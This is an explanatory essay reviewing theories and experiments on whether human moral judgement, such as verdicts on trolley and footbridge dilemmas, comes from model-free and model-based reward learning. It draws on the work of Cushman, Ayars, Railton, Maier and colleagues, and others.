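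Researchers have tried to get around this by studying infants, who have had much less time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies one puppet that helped a climber up a hill and another that pushed the climber down, and most of the babies reached for the helper. When the ManyBabies consortium repeated the experiment across dozens of laboratories, only about half did, as expected by chance. Even a reliable preference for the helper would not show that babies think the other puppet did anything wrong.

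## Reward learning as a model of moral judgement

Model-free learning alone can't explain why children excuse talking in class once the teacher allows it. But adults condemn some acts even when they know the results would be good, and these judgements look more like the output of a stored value. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that many of them do come from stored values. On his theory, model-free learning produces some moral judgements and model-based learning produces others, and some dilemmas feel difficult because the two conflict.

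### The switch and the footbridge

Cushman's main examples are two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the *switch* case, which Malle's participants judged, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, reports that most people think flipping the switch is permissible, but about 90% think pushing the man is wrong. Psychologists call sacrificing one person for five "utilitarian" and refusing to do so "deontological", after the moral theories that seem to recommend these choices.

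The psychologist Joshua Greene had explained the difference as a conflict between emotion and reasoning. In his account, the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional reaction that overrides reasoning about the numbers, while the thought of flipping a switch doesn't. Cushman found this too crude, because the utilitarian choice also involves feeling. Someone who flips the switch has worked out that five is more than one, but must also care about saving the larger number. Cushman therefore divided moral judgements by whether people attach value to an act or to its outcome.

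Experiments on rats show that the two kinds of value can differ. Experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat until they no longer wanted any. Rats with brain lesions that stopped model-based learning from guiding their behaviour went on pressing the lever, because pressing still had the value it acquired when they were hungry.

Cushman explains the footbridge case by what people learn from experience about pushing. A child pushes another child, who cries, and an adult scolds the one who pushed. After enough such episodes, and perhaps some films in which people get hurt, pushing has a negative model-free value. This value doesn't depend on what would happen on the bridge, so it counts against pushing however many people the push would save. A model-based learner instead predicts one death from pushing and five from not pushing, and so favours pushing. In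 the switch case nothing opposes the model-based answer, because flipping switches seldom hurts anyone and so hasn't acquired a negative model-free value.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce opposite choices. In the example, each death counts as −1, years of scoldings have given pushing people a stored value of −6, and a person adds the value of the act to the value of its outcome.

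| Choice | Value of the outcome | Stored value of the act | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| Don't push | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Flip the switch | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave the switch alone | −5 | 0 | −5 |

This person flips the switch but refuses to push. If ten people were on the track instead of five, standing by would have a value of −10 and the person would push. In this version of the theory, the prohibition on pushing is strong, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

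So far the theory explains what someone would do on the bridge, but most participants in these studies judge what somebody else did. Cushman and his colleagues think people do this by *evaluative simulation*. They imagine performing the act themselves, notice how bad it would feel, and condemn the other person accordingly. The theory therefore requires both that a history of punishment makes an act aversive and that this aversion leads people to condemn the act in others.

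People also condemn many acts they have never performed, so they must be able to acquire model-free values by watching others or hearing about the consequences. Ayars calls the evidence for this tentative. Some brain-imaging studies found the expected learning signals when people watched someone else receive a reward, but others did not, and the signals tended to be weaker than those from direct experience.

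### Harming someone as a means

A history of being punished for pushing can't explain every judgement of this kind. Most people would object to poisoning one person's drink to save five others, even though people are rarely scolded for stirring powder into a glass. People can also judge the same movement differently. They judge a pilot who bombs civilians as a means to some goal more harshly than one who bombs an enemy and kills civilians as a side effect, although both press the same button.

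Cushman answers that model-free learning can attach values to acts described more abstractly. In his example, making a sandwich involves getting cheese, which involves opening the refrigerator. Someone who has often made sandwiches does not have to work out why cheese is useful each time. Choosing the subgoal "obtain cheese" while pursuing the goal "make a sandwich" has turned out well before, so the choice itself has a positive value.

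The same kind of learning could give a negative value to the mental act of choosing harm to a person as a subgoal. When people have chosen to harm someone to achieve another goal, the victim has usually been distressed and others have often reprimanded them. On the footbridge, hitting the man with the trolley is part of the plan, because his body has to stop it. In the switch case, the subgoal is to divert the trolley, and the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Cushman argues that the footbridge plan therefore triggers a negative value and the switch plan does not.

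He gives a related explanation for why people usually think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Model-free learning stores values mainly for things a person does. Letting someone die has no comparable stored value, so people have to condemn it by thinking about the outcome.

Molly Crockett published a very similar proposal the same year. According to Ayars, Crockett explains the effect of intention differently, but objections about aversion and people's histories of reward apply to both theories.

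### Fake guns and stage knives

In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform acts that looked violent, after explaining that the acts were harmless. Participants pointed a fake gun at an experimenter, drew a dull knife across his throat and smacked a baby doll against a table. The researchers measured how much blood vessels away from the heart constricted, a sign of aversion. The vessels constricted more in people who performed the acts than in people who watched someone else perform them or who made similar movements that didn't resemble violence.

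The comparison with watching matters because picturing a real shooting might be enough to upset someone. People who watch can picture one too, so Cushman concluded that the aversion was to performing the act. Holding the gun might make the picture more vivid, though. Even if it doesn't, the result supports only part of the theory. It shows that an act can feel bad when a person expects no harm from it, but not that punishment made it feel bad. Few of the participants can ever have shot anyone, so few can have been punished for it.

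Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman tested whether such aversions predict moral judgements. They developed one scale for aversion to acts without their usual results and another for aversion to bad outcomes. On the first, people reported how upset they would feel about acts such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a fake knife during a play. The second included watching a football player break a leg. People who scored high on the act scale tended to give deontological answers to moral dilemmas. Scores on the outcome scale predicted those answers weakly or not at all.

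This is better evidence for the link between aversion and condemnation, but Ayars points out that it is only a correlation. People who firmly accept a rule against killing may object to pushing the man because it breaks the rule, and may dislike even a pretend stabbing because it resembles breaking it. Their acceptance of the rule would explain both scores, and their aversion need not have produced the judgement.

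Supporters also note that people who are more averse to incest themselves more strongly condemn it between consenting siblings when nobody is harmed. But Cushman accepts that evolution probably supplied at least part of that aversion. If so, this may show that personal aversion affects moral judgement while giving little support to the idea that the aversion comes from reward.

### Why aversion isn't condemnation

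Ayars's most serious objection is that people find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong. Someone who has had a car accident may dread driving, and someone else may hate returning to a place where he once embarrassed himself. Neither has any tendency to think the act is immoral.

She describes Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning. One day an armed robber walks in and threatens to shoot the customers. Sam had expected a pleasant half hour, so the robbery produces a very large prediction error. If going to the café had a value of 2 and the robbery counts as −50, the update used earlier for found wallets would lower that value to −8.4 in one morning. Sam may never enter a café again. But it would be strange if he began to regard café customers with moral suspicion, or felt guilty when he next joined them. Evaluative simulation seems to predict that he would, because imagining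 himself doing what they do feels terrible.

A defender could reply that only aversions learned from hurting other people lead to condemnation. This reply doesn't work for a purely model-free theory, because a model-free value contains no record of whether a victim's tears or a robber's gun produced it. If Sam can tell his aversion to cafés from his aversion to pushing people, and treats only the aversion to pushing as a sign of wrongdoing, he must be using something besides the two values.

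Cushman's own experiment with a fake gun raises the same difficulty for him. Pointing the gun at someone was aversive enough to constrict participants' blood vessels, yet Ayars infers that none of them thought they were doing anything wrong. Her inference is very plausible, and it would be easy to check by asking people.

Ayars also considers whether people excused the fake gun simply because nothing bad resulted. She argues that if good results were enough to cancel the effect of an aversion, people would accept pushing the man off the footbridge, since it saves four lives on balance. This step is less secure, because the man on the footbridge dies and the fake gun hurts nobody. Someone who condemned an act whenever it was both aversive and harmful to a victim would give the usual answer in both cases. But that person's judgement would still depend on more than the stored value of the act,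 which is what Ayars needs to show.

### Different childhoods, similar verdicts

If punishment makes pushing aversive and the aversion makes people condemn it, people with different histories of punishment should give different verdicts. Ayars found little evidence for this in 2016. One study found that children as young as three condemn pushing the man, and she doubts that the vast majority of them have had enough experience of pushing by that age.

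Comparing men and women provides another test. In many cultures, boys use physical force more than girls do and watch more violent television. If using or seeing more force leads to more bad consequences, men should have a more negative value for pushing and condemn the footbridge act more than women do. An online study of 8,778 people instead found that men were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several. It also found little or no difference between people of different cultures, religions and levels of education, although exposure to violence varies between such groups and tends to be higher among people with less money and education.

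These comparisons are weaker than they look because they measure how much force people have experienced, but not how it was rewarded. A boy who pushes others off the swing and gets the swing has been rewarded for pushing. If adults also tolerate pushing more from boys than from girls, men could learn a less negative value for pushing, and the small difference in the study would be in the direction the theory predicts.

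Cushman can also use the learning rule to explain why people's moral judgements agree. As with the man fined for keeping wallets, the value of an act hardly changes after about ten equal penalties. A child scolded fifteen times for pushing and a child scolded a hundred times would therefore assign pushing almost the same value, though differences in severity would still matter. Ayars considers a similar reply, that a little unavoidable experience is enough to make nearly everyone condemn pushing, and says that evidence for such a threshold would greatly help the theory.

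If girls condemn pushing because they are born with a stronger aversion to violence, that would explain the lack of a sex difference, but reward would no longer explain their judgement. A defender of the reward theory gives up more of it each time they use innate aversions to explain why people's judgements don't match their history of reward and punishment.

Cushman predicted more specifically that people will think a typically harmful act worse than an unusual one that does the same damage. He suggested comparing a push with the hands to a push with the buttocks. Ayars objects that people might excuse the odder push because it is funny. Greene and colleagues found that people were as likely to condemn a push with a long pole, also an unusual way of hurting someone, as a push with the hands. Ayars adds her own case, in which the man stands so close to the edge that the lightest nudge would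 send him over. Light nudges normally do no harm, so their stored value should be mild, but nudging him to his death seems no better than shoving him.

Comparing existing groups cannot isolate the effect of reward, because boys and girls differ in many ways besides how often they are punished for pushing. Since 2020, researchers have begun to vary the outcomes from trial to trial in the laboratory.

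### Harm intended and harm foreseen

Ayars objects that Cushman's account of intention compares the wrong pair of acts. Cushman says that choosing to harm a person has a worse history than choosing to divert a train, which is surely true. But anyone who flips the switch knows that it will kill someone, so the act also fits the description "do something that I know will harm a person", and acts of that kind have led to tears and reprimands too. To explain why the footbridge case seems worse, Cushman has to show either that model-free learning ignores harms that people foresee but don't intend, or that intended harms have usually had worse results for the person who caused them.

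The first possibility conflicts with his own group's work. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman say that people can acquire aversions to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. In their study, scores on the act scale also weakly predicted objections to cases like the switch, where the harm is only a side effect. That would be surprising if such harms had no stored value.

In a 2015 experiment by Cushman and Morris, participants chose between numbers on a screen. Choosing 1 or 3 led to a blue screen with a probability of 0.8, but sometimes led to a green one. When someone chose 1 and unexpectedly reached a green screen with a high reward, they became more likely to choose 3 on the next trial. A learner with a good model of the game would have had no reason to switch, because the reward came from green and 3 also usually leads to blue. Cushman and Morris concluded that the reward had strengthened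 the choice of "get to blue" as a goal.

This is important evidence that model-free values can attach to abstract acts. But participants both aimed for blue and expected it, so the experiment couldn't show whether the value attached to the goal or to the foreseen result. Testing Cushman's explanation would require an outcome that people clearly foresee but aren't aiming for.

There is also a practical reason to doubt that the learning system would ignore foreseen but unintended results. A man who has learned not to touch fire on purpose should also hesitate to reach through a fire for food he dropped. If he had learned to avoid only intentional touching, he would keep getting burned.

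The alternative is that people have suffered more for intended harms. The victim's injury can't explain this difference in the trolley cases, since the man on the bridge and the man on the track both die. Another study found that people feel more pain when they think someone hurt them intentionally, but it compared intentional harm with accidental harm, not with harm that someone foresaw and accepted.

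Punishment looks more promising, because people often blame intended harm more. Ayars replies that they rarely excuse harm that someone merely foresaw. According to a standard version of the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may knowingly cause a harm only if the act is otherwise permissible, the harm is not intended, there is no other way to achieve the good result, and the harm is not out of proportion to that result. The switch case meets these conditions, but few events in childhood do. For example, a child who pulls a toy from the bottom of a shelf, knowing that everything on top will fall and break, still gets scolded.

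Ayars may overstate this. The theory only needs adults to scold the child at the shelf less than a child who smashes the same things deliberately; they don't have to excuse her. Nobody seems to have measured that difference, so Ayars's objection shows that Cushman's assumption lacks support, not that it is false. But if adults scold the deliberate child more because they think she acted worse, their distinction between intended and foreseen harm partly explains the child's, and the reward theory must still explain how the adults came to draw it.

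### Adding a rule and losing the economy

Ayars proposes that people must also recognise that an act breaks a moral rule before they condemn it. Sam knows of no rule against drinking coffee, so his fear does not become moral condemnation. Pointing a fake gun at someone resembles an act a rule forbids, but participants know it does not break the rule. Pushing the man off the bridge breaks a rule against intentionally harming people.

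Recognising that an act breaks a rule may not be enough to make people condemn it as immoral. Ayars draws on the philosopher Shaun Nichols's 2002 proposal that people treat rules as moral when feelings back them. In her account, people condemn the push because it breaks a rule against intentional harm and because pushing someone feels terrible. Model-free learning could supply part of that feeling, which would help explain why people experience this rule so differently from a rule about where to park.

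The combined account fits some data that a stored value alone doesn't. Greene and colleagues found that using bodily force made an act seem worse only when the harm was intended. If the aversion to force could produce condemnation by itself, force should also make unintended harm seem worse. But the finding doesn't require a rule, since a theory that combined two learned values in some other way might also predict it. The combined account also faces the same difficulty that Kelly and colleagues found for Nichols's proposal when they asked about funeral cannibalism.

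Adding rules to Cushman's theory removes much of its appeal, which lies partly in how little it assumes. People need only notice harm and who caused it, and have the two kinds of learning that researchers already use to explain many other choices. A rule such as the doctrine of double effect is complicated and parents hardly ever state it, so some philosophers infer that children must be born with knowledge of such rules. Nichols and several colleagues, including Ayars, have argued against that inference, but any theory in which children hold such rules has to explain how they acquire them. If people recognise breaches of rules, it is also less clear how much of the judgement the stored values explain.

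Cushman allowed for rules by suggesting that applying a rule can itself be a mental act with a model-free value. A girl whose parents praised her whenever she mentioned fairness might come to think of fairness whenever people share out a cake. This would explain why she thinks of the rule, but not how she knows what it requires or how she tells an unfair share from a fair one. For both, she needs some representation of the rule, and a number attached to the act of thinking about it is not one.

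If Ayars is right, the process behind even the footbridge judgement can't be reduced to model-free values, though that judgement was supposed to be the best case for the reduction. Her objections don't rule out the more modest claim that learned aversions contribute to the judgement and affect how strongly people hold it. Nor do they rule out that people learn the rules themselves through some broader kind of reward learning.

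### Broader theories of moral learning

Cushman said that learning stored values accounts for only some moral norms, and he assigned utilitarian judgements to model-based learning. His theory would reduce the process behind both groups of judgements to reward learning only if a prediction of how many people will die counts as a "reward value". Later theories rely less on reward and more on what learners know about other people.

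The philosopher Peter Railton thinks people can acquire a moral outlook by learning about the world in general, without an innate moral faculty. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, begins from features that moral thinking should have according to many moral theories. It should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of anyone's authority. It should also guide what people think and do, and treat harm and benefit to others as mattering in themselves. Railton then has to decide only whether learning can lead a child to think in this way, not which moral theory is true.

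Railton models this on how rats learn a maze. As a rat approaches a fork, activity in its brain's map of the maze spreads briefly down each path ahead. When the rat rests, activity sometimes traces short cuts it has never taken. A creature that only stored the value of past turns would have no use for such a map. Railton argues that infants build comparable maps of the people around them, and that a good map needs more than the child's own point of view. If a new babysitter plays favourites, a child who is today's favourite still benefits from learning this, because somebody else may be the favourite tomorrow.

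This explains how a selfish learner could learn to represent what happens to others, but not yet why the learner would care about them. To fill that gap, Railton cites evidence that children between 12 and 16 months try to find out why someone is distressed and offer help without encouragement. He also cites an experiment by Crockett and colleagues, in which adults on the whole paid more to prevent a mild electric shock to a stranger than to themselves. A reward theorist can reply that these adults had received years of approval for being considerate. That reply is harder to make about one-year-olds, although they too may have learned that other people's crying is unpleasant and that helping sometimes stops it.

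Railton's most striking example is the "independent vegetarian". From about the age of six, some children refuse meat although their families eat it, and they mention the suffering of animals more often than children from vegetarian families do. Their parents presumably praised them for finishing their dinner, so if judging meat-eating wrong were only a learned value for eating meat, it is hard to see how they would have come to that judgement. They seem to have extended to animals a concern they first learned to have for people. This is strong evidence against a theory based on the rewards for one kind of act, but weaker evidence against a theory in which a child can find the thought of an animal in pain punishing.

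Some of Railton's other evidence has held up less well. He relied on Hamlin's puppet experiments, whose results the ManyBabies laboratories later failed to reproduce. He also thought it unlikely that most parents had explicitly rewarded their children for distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. That is probably true, but Blair's account doesn't require such rewards, because it holds that children learn the distinction from the victim's distress.

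Reward is central to Railton's theory. The same brain signals that track food and money also track whether someone is trustworthy, and errors in prediction lead people to revise their expectations. But he calls "learning" a success term, meaning that someone who learns gets something right. On his view, a moral judgement can express a detailed understanding of people and harms, even when it feels like a sudden intuition. Someone who grows up around an unrepresentative sample of people can misjudge others, and may correct the mistake after working with them towards a common goal. Railton claims that moral judgement is learned from experience, but it can be learned this way and still be much more than a set of reward values.

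Adam Morris and Cushman later asked where norms could affect a learner of this kind. The woman on the bus might return the wallet because she expects her neighbours to despise her if she keeps it, in which case the norm has changed the consequences she predicts. She might find keeping it unpleasant in itself, in which case the norm has changed what she finds rewarding. Or she might have returned lost things so often that she does it without considering the alternatives. She would return the wallet in all three cases, but on an empty bus she would keep it in the first case and probably return it in the other two.

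Their framework clarifies what psychologists should test, but it is mainly about why people comply with norms. It doesn't imply that judging an act wrong is the same as expecting contempt, feeling discomfort or having a habit. A woman could judge that she ought to return the wallet and still not return it, even though the norm had affected her in one of these ways.

*Resource-rational contractualism*, a theory by Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Cushman, makes agreement the standard instead of reward. It holds that people would ideally settle moral questions by working out what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain. Bargaining takes time and effort, so people mostly rely on quicker methods, such as following a rule or comparing outcomes. This is "resource-rational" because it makes good use of limited time and thought. In a café queue, for example, most people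 follow the rule against pushing in. But someone who only wants a napkin from the counter may ask themselves whether anyone waiting would object, and conclude that it's fine.

Values learned from reward could still be useful here, because they are quick to consult and usually favour conduct that other people accept. But the theory doesn't reduce the process of moral judgement to consulting these values, since people can also imagine an agreement or apply a rule to a new situation. The theory can also be used to identify when a learned value has led someone astray. For example, the woman who has profited from two stolen wallets has a positive value for keeping the next one, but its owner would never agree to that.

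## Experiments in which outcomes change moral judgements

Ayars could only compare existing groups. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) randomly assigned 2,328 people in four online experiments to different histories of outcomes, then asked for their moral judgements.

### Thirteen dilemmas with endings

Each participant read 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a rough count of harms and benefits favoured the other. In one, set in 1987, a ferry between Belgium and England is sinking, and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. The participant can push him off, which will probably kill him, or leave him there, in which case many of the people behind him will probably drown. Participants rated how morally right it would be to push him, from 0 to 100, and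 chose whether to do it. They then read what happened and rated the outcome from −100 to 100.

The endings depended on the participant's group. In the *calculation group*, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option always turned out badly. If the participant pushed the man, everyone else climbed to safety. Otherwise, they all drowned. In the *rule group*, the endings were reversed. If the man was left alone, he soon stumbled off the ladder by himself and the others escaped, but if he was pushed, he caught his foot and took the ladder down with him. The man died in all four endings, which differed in whether anyone else survived.

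In eight dilemmas, answering "yes" meant doing what the cost-benefit count favoured. In the other five, it meant doing what a rule favoured, such as quitting a veterinary job that involves experiments on animals. Someone who merely learned to answer "yes" would therefore have had bad outcomes in some dilemmas, whichever group they were in.

In the first experiment, the share of the calculation group choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. In the rule group, it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Maier and colleagues found the same trends in the other three experiments. The shifts are clear but moderate. Nearly a third of the calculation group still followed a rule in the last dilemma, even though doing so had never turned out well.

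Ratings of moral rightness changed less. The table shows the estimated change in these ratings, with 95% confidence intervals, for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number in the dilemma.

| Group | Acts the cost-benefit count favours | Acts a rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation group | +2.40 (0.56 to 4.24) | −0.96 (−3.33 to 1.42) |
| Rule group | −1.23 (−3.01 to 0.56) | +1.68 (−0.74 to 4.09) |

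If these are natural logarithms, the thirteenth dilemma is about 2.6 units from the first, so the largest change is about 6 points on a 100-point scale. All four changes are in the predicted direction, but only one interval excludes zero. The gap between the two kinds of act changed significantly in the calculation group (p = 0.028) but not quite in the rule group (p = 0.057). In the second experiment, it did not change significantly in either group, although an analysis of all the studies together showed an effect on ratings.

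This matters for a reduction of process because such a reduction is a claim about judgement. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants took the rating question to be about whether the act was right regardless of what followed. They also suggest that reputation affects people's stated judgements more than their choices. If the first suggestion is correct, these participants distinguished between whether an act was right and whether it turned out well, and the endings mostly affected what they decided to do.

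### Learning about strategies or about acts

In Cushman's theory, people learn values for acts and for their outcomes. Maier and colleagues propose that people also learn values for ways of deciding, which they call *metacognitive* learning. A learned value for pushing people off ladders would be little help if the next dilemma were about buying stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. But someone who pushed a man off a ladder and saw that this saved others might become more willing to weigh costs and benefits in general.

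They tested this by fitting six models to each person's choices. Two of the models learned about the strategies "follow the rule" and "weigh costs and benefits", two learned about acting and not acting, and two learned nothing. In the second, third and fourth experiments, the strategy models were the best fit for 86% to 93% of people in the calculation group, but only 28% to 42% of people in the rule group. In every experiment, the models that learned about acting and not acting were the best fit for more people in the rule group than the strategy models were.

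Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there is only one strategy of weighing costs and benefits but many rules. Learning that telling the truth turned out well teaches someone little about whether to kill. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by keeping the rule the same across dilemmas. The rival models are also crude. They count both pushing a man off a ladder and quitting a job simply as doing what the question proposes, so people who learned about particular rules would fit neither kind of model well.

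For at least 95% of participants, some learning model fit better than a model without learning. Maier and colleagues infer that at most 5% are strict deontologists, who would keep following moral rules however bad the results had been. This inference seems too strong, because a learning model can fit someone best even if that person changed only a little, and people may be more willing to experiment in a story than in real life.

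The second experiment also tested for the aversion to acts that Cushman's theory predicts. Participants imagined firing a prop gun at a fellow actor's face and reported how distressed they felt. If bad endings had made breaking rules aversive in itself, the rule group should have found this more upsetting, but the groups hardly differed. Thirteen stories may be too few to change a feeling people have had since childhood. Still, the endings changed participants' choices without measurably changing this aversion, which suggests that they affected choices in some other way.

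### Donations and stated convictions

After the dilemmas, participants filled in a questionnaire about sacrificing some people to help others. In each of the first three experiments, the calculation group approved of this more than the rule group did, by 0.42 to 0.56 standard deviations. About twenty minutes of reading could shift these scores, even though psychologists usually treat them as stable traits.

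Participants in the second experiment also divided £200 between two medical charities, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional research. The calculation group gave the first charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 in the rule group. This difference was only just significant, and there was no significant difference across all participants in a larger experiment with three such decisions.

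The effect on donations was clearer among people whose choices showed strong evidence of learning about strategies. In the fourth experiment, these people showed the effect about two hours later on average, even in what looked like an unrelated study by researchers at another university. This makes it unlikely that they were just trying to please the experimenters. But the researchers identified these learners from choices they made after reading different endings, so the comparison is no longer fully random. People who already liked weighing costs and benefits may have been easier to classify as learners in the calculation group, and those who already liked rules may have been easier to classify in the rule group. The questionnaire results for all participants in the first three experiments don't have this problem.

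It is less clear whether the participants changed their moral standards or their beliefs about what works. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after it harms several patients has changed her mind about the drug, not about whether harming patients is bad. In the second experiment, participants predicted how two new dilemmas would turn out. When the cost-benefit count favoured acting, the calculation group rated acting about 8 points more likely to turn out well than not acting, on a 100-point scale, and the rule group rated it about 5 points less likely. Many of the changed choices could come from participants applying the same moral standard to different expectations.

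The questionnaire is harder to explain this way. One of its statements is that harming an innocent person is right if it is a *necessary means* to helping several others. The benefit is part of the statement, so people's expectations about whether such plans succeed shouldn't affect their answers. Either the endings changed what people thought was right, or people doubted the statement's assumption that the harm would work, as they might well do after reading about a dozen failed rescues.

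### The two-step task

Maier and colleagues' experiments were not designed to tell model-based from model-free learning. Psychologists usually distinguish the two with the *two-step task*, in which a person's choice leads to one of two situations, which then leads to a good or bad outcome. Each choice usually leads to one particular situation (a *common transition*) but sometimes to the other (a *rare transition*). The two kinds of learner respond differently to an outcome that follows a rare transition.

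Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, built a moral version of the task. A runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens is approaching a railway junction. On the left track, it may contaminate a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills roughly 2% of those infected. On the right track, which is closed, it may kill a colleague working there. Going left follows the rules against killing and against using a closed track, while going right puts fewer lives at risk. The computer that carries out the decision sends the wagon down the track that wasn't chosen 30% of the time. On either track, the wagon may also do no harm, and the chance of this drifts during the task.

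Suppose a participant sends the wagon left, the computer sends it right by mistake, and the colleague jumps clear. All values start at 0, the good outcome counts as +1, and the learning rate is 0.5. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the good outcome, so the value of choosing left rises to 0.5, the value of choosing right stays at 0, and the learner chooses left again.

A model-based learner credits the track where the wagon ended up. Having the wagon on the right track is now worth 0.5, and having it on the left track is still worth 0. Choosing right gets it onto the right track 70% of the time, so the two choices are worth

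right: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

left: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15.

This learner switches to the right track. If the computer had sent the wagon left as chosen and the wagon had done no harm there, both learners would have chosen left again.

Tahmasebi and colleagues gave this task to 130 people, who each made 125 decisions. When the computer had obeyed, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made a mistake, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. The outcome had an overall effect on whether people repeated their choice, which is the mark of model-free learning (odds ratio 1.08). This effect also depended on whether the computer had obeyed, which is the mark of model-based learning (odds ratio 1.09). In a model that combined both kinds of learning, the model-based kind had an average weight of 45%.

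Both effects are small, since an odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and people mostly stuck with their choice whatever happened. After a computer error, the outcome made no difference to what people did next. A mixture of the two kinds of learning could produce this pattern if they cancelled out, but people may instead have simply ignored outcomes that were the computer's fault. That would be natural in a moral task, since people commonly think they are less responsible for what a faulty machine did.

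Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge that, because the dilemma was the same every time, participants may have learned only which track or which key had recently been safer. If so, their choices could have changed without any change in their moral judgements. The researchers measured which track people chose but didn't ask after each outcome whether choosing it was right.

### Avoiding harm to a stranger

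In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) used a two-step task in which participants chose between pictures that could lead to painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. The analysis covered 36 people, each making 272 choices. Model-based learning had an average weight of 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. This was mainly because they were quicker to abandon a choice after it had hurt the stranger, even if a rare transition was responsible.

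Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may avoid hurting others partly by habit, which would be useful because such acts are nearly always forbidden. Participants who relied more on model-free learning for the stranger also objected more to harming one person to help several, as Cushman would expect, but this was an exploratory correlation of 0.37 in a small sample. Another result fits his theory less well. Cushman connects model-free learning with judging acts by how unpleasant they would be to perform, but the researchers found no significant link between this kind of judgement and how much people switched after hurting the stranger. People who switched more tended to judge acts by how much the victim suffered.

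*Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026) found a different pattern. In this newer study, 92 adults earned points for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. They used less model-based learning for the stranger, but the weight of model-free learning was about the same for both. The gap in model-based learning was smaller for participants who cared more about others' shares. Huang and colleagues think people were less willing to make a mental effort for someone else. The earlier study used shocks instead of points, so each result may be correct for its own task.

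Neither study shows how anyone comes to think that hurting a stranger is wrong. The pictures had no moral content, and participants already knew that shocks hurt. Lockwood and colleagues say that adults who learned as children that harm is wrong still have to learn which acts avoid harm in new situations.

### Teaching arbitrary rules with the word "correct"

Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, came closest to using a reward with no moral value of its own. Participants read that kidnappers would kill one of two groups of hostages and release the other, and had to choose which group to save. A picture of a die represented each group, with small human figures inside each spot. Both dice showed the same number of people, but one had fewer spots with more people in each. The computer called the die with fewer spots "correct" for some participants and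 the die with more spots "correct" for others. A third set of participants received no feedback.

Within 30 rounds, most people learned the rule they were taught, and they kept using it for 20 more rounds without feedback. Those rewarded for choosing fewer spots did so 94% of the time during training and 97% afterwards. Nobody has a prior moral conviction about how hostages should be grouped into spots, so the feedback must have produced this preference.

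In a second experiment with 240 people, one group of hostages was larger than the other in the final rounds. When the rule they had learned favoured the smaller group, people chose the larger group about two-thirds of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for those who had received no feedback. Kusev and colleagues emphasise that most choices favoured saving more lives. The effect of the feedback is at least as interesting, since the word "correct", repeated over 30 rounds, led people to let more hostages die in about a third of their choices. Results varied widely between individuals, and the experiment used imaginary hostages.

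This shows that feedback can change what people choose in a moral story. It doesn't show that anyone came to think the smaller group *ought* to be saved, because Kusev and colleagues measured choices and didn't ask for moral judgements. Many participants may have treated the task as a puzzle and learned which answer the computer would accept without believing it was right.

### Where the evaluation comes from

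In Maier and colleagues' model, the reward r is the participant's own rating of how good or bad the outcome was, divided by 100. Suppose two people push the man off the ladder and read that everyone else survived. One rates the outcome +60 and the other, horrified at having killed him, rates it −40. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value the model assigns to weighing costs and benefits rises from 0 to 0.12 for the first person and falls from 0 to −0.08 for the second, even though the outcome was the same.

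The experiments show how people who already think it bad for passengers to drown come to prefer one way of deciding. But thinking it bad is itself the kind of evaluation that a reduction has to explain, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the experiments to reduce moral judgement to reward. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that using each participant's own ratings sidesteps the question of how people decide which outcomes are morally good.

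In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) found that participants who had to learn which acts led to morally conflicting outcomes had substantially different preferences, and some chose what benefited themselves. To predict what such people will learn, an experimenter has to know what they already value.

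A reward theorist can reply that this evaluation was learned too. Banknotes work as rewards for adults only because those adults learned long ago that money buys food and other things. Similarly, a toddler may find another child's crying unpleasant, as Blair supposes, and later find the thought of people drowning unpleasant because it is connected with crying, scolding and loss. By adulthood, the thought alone could act as a punishment. Lockwood and colleagues point out that anyone who has watched small children fight over a toy knows that children aren't born averse to hurting others. Lieder, in *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, a summary of a talk, claims that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others learn to give those others more weight.

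The reply is coherent as long as the chain begins with something that isn't already a moral judgement, such as discomfort at a noise. So the objection doesn't show that a reduction of process is false. But the 13 dilemmas don't support the reply, because people would make the same choices whether they learned their concern for drowning passengers from reward, reached it by reasoning or were born with it. Lieder's claim doesn't settle the matter either, because a person who notices what happened to a stranger may be learning from a reward, or may have found out something that matters by a standard she already held.

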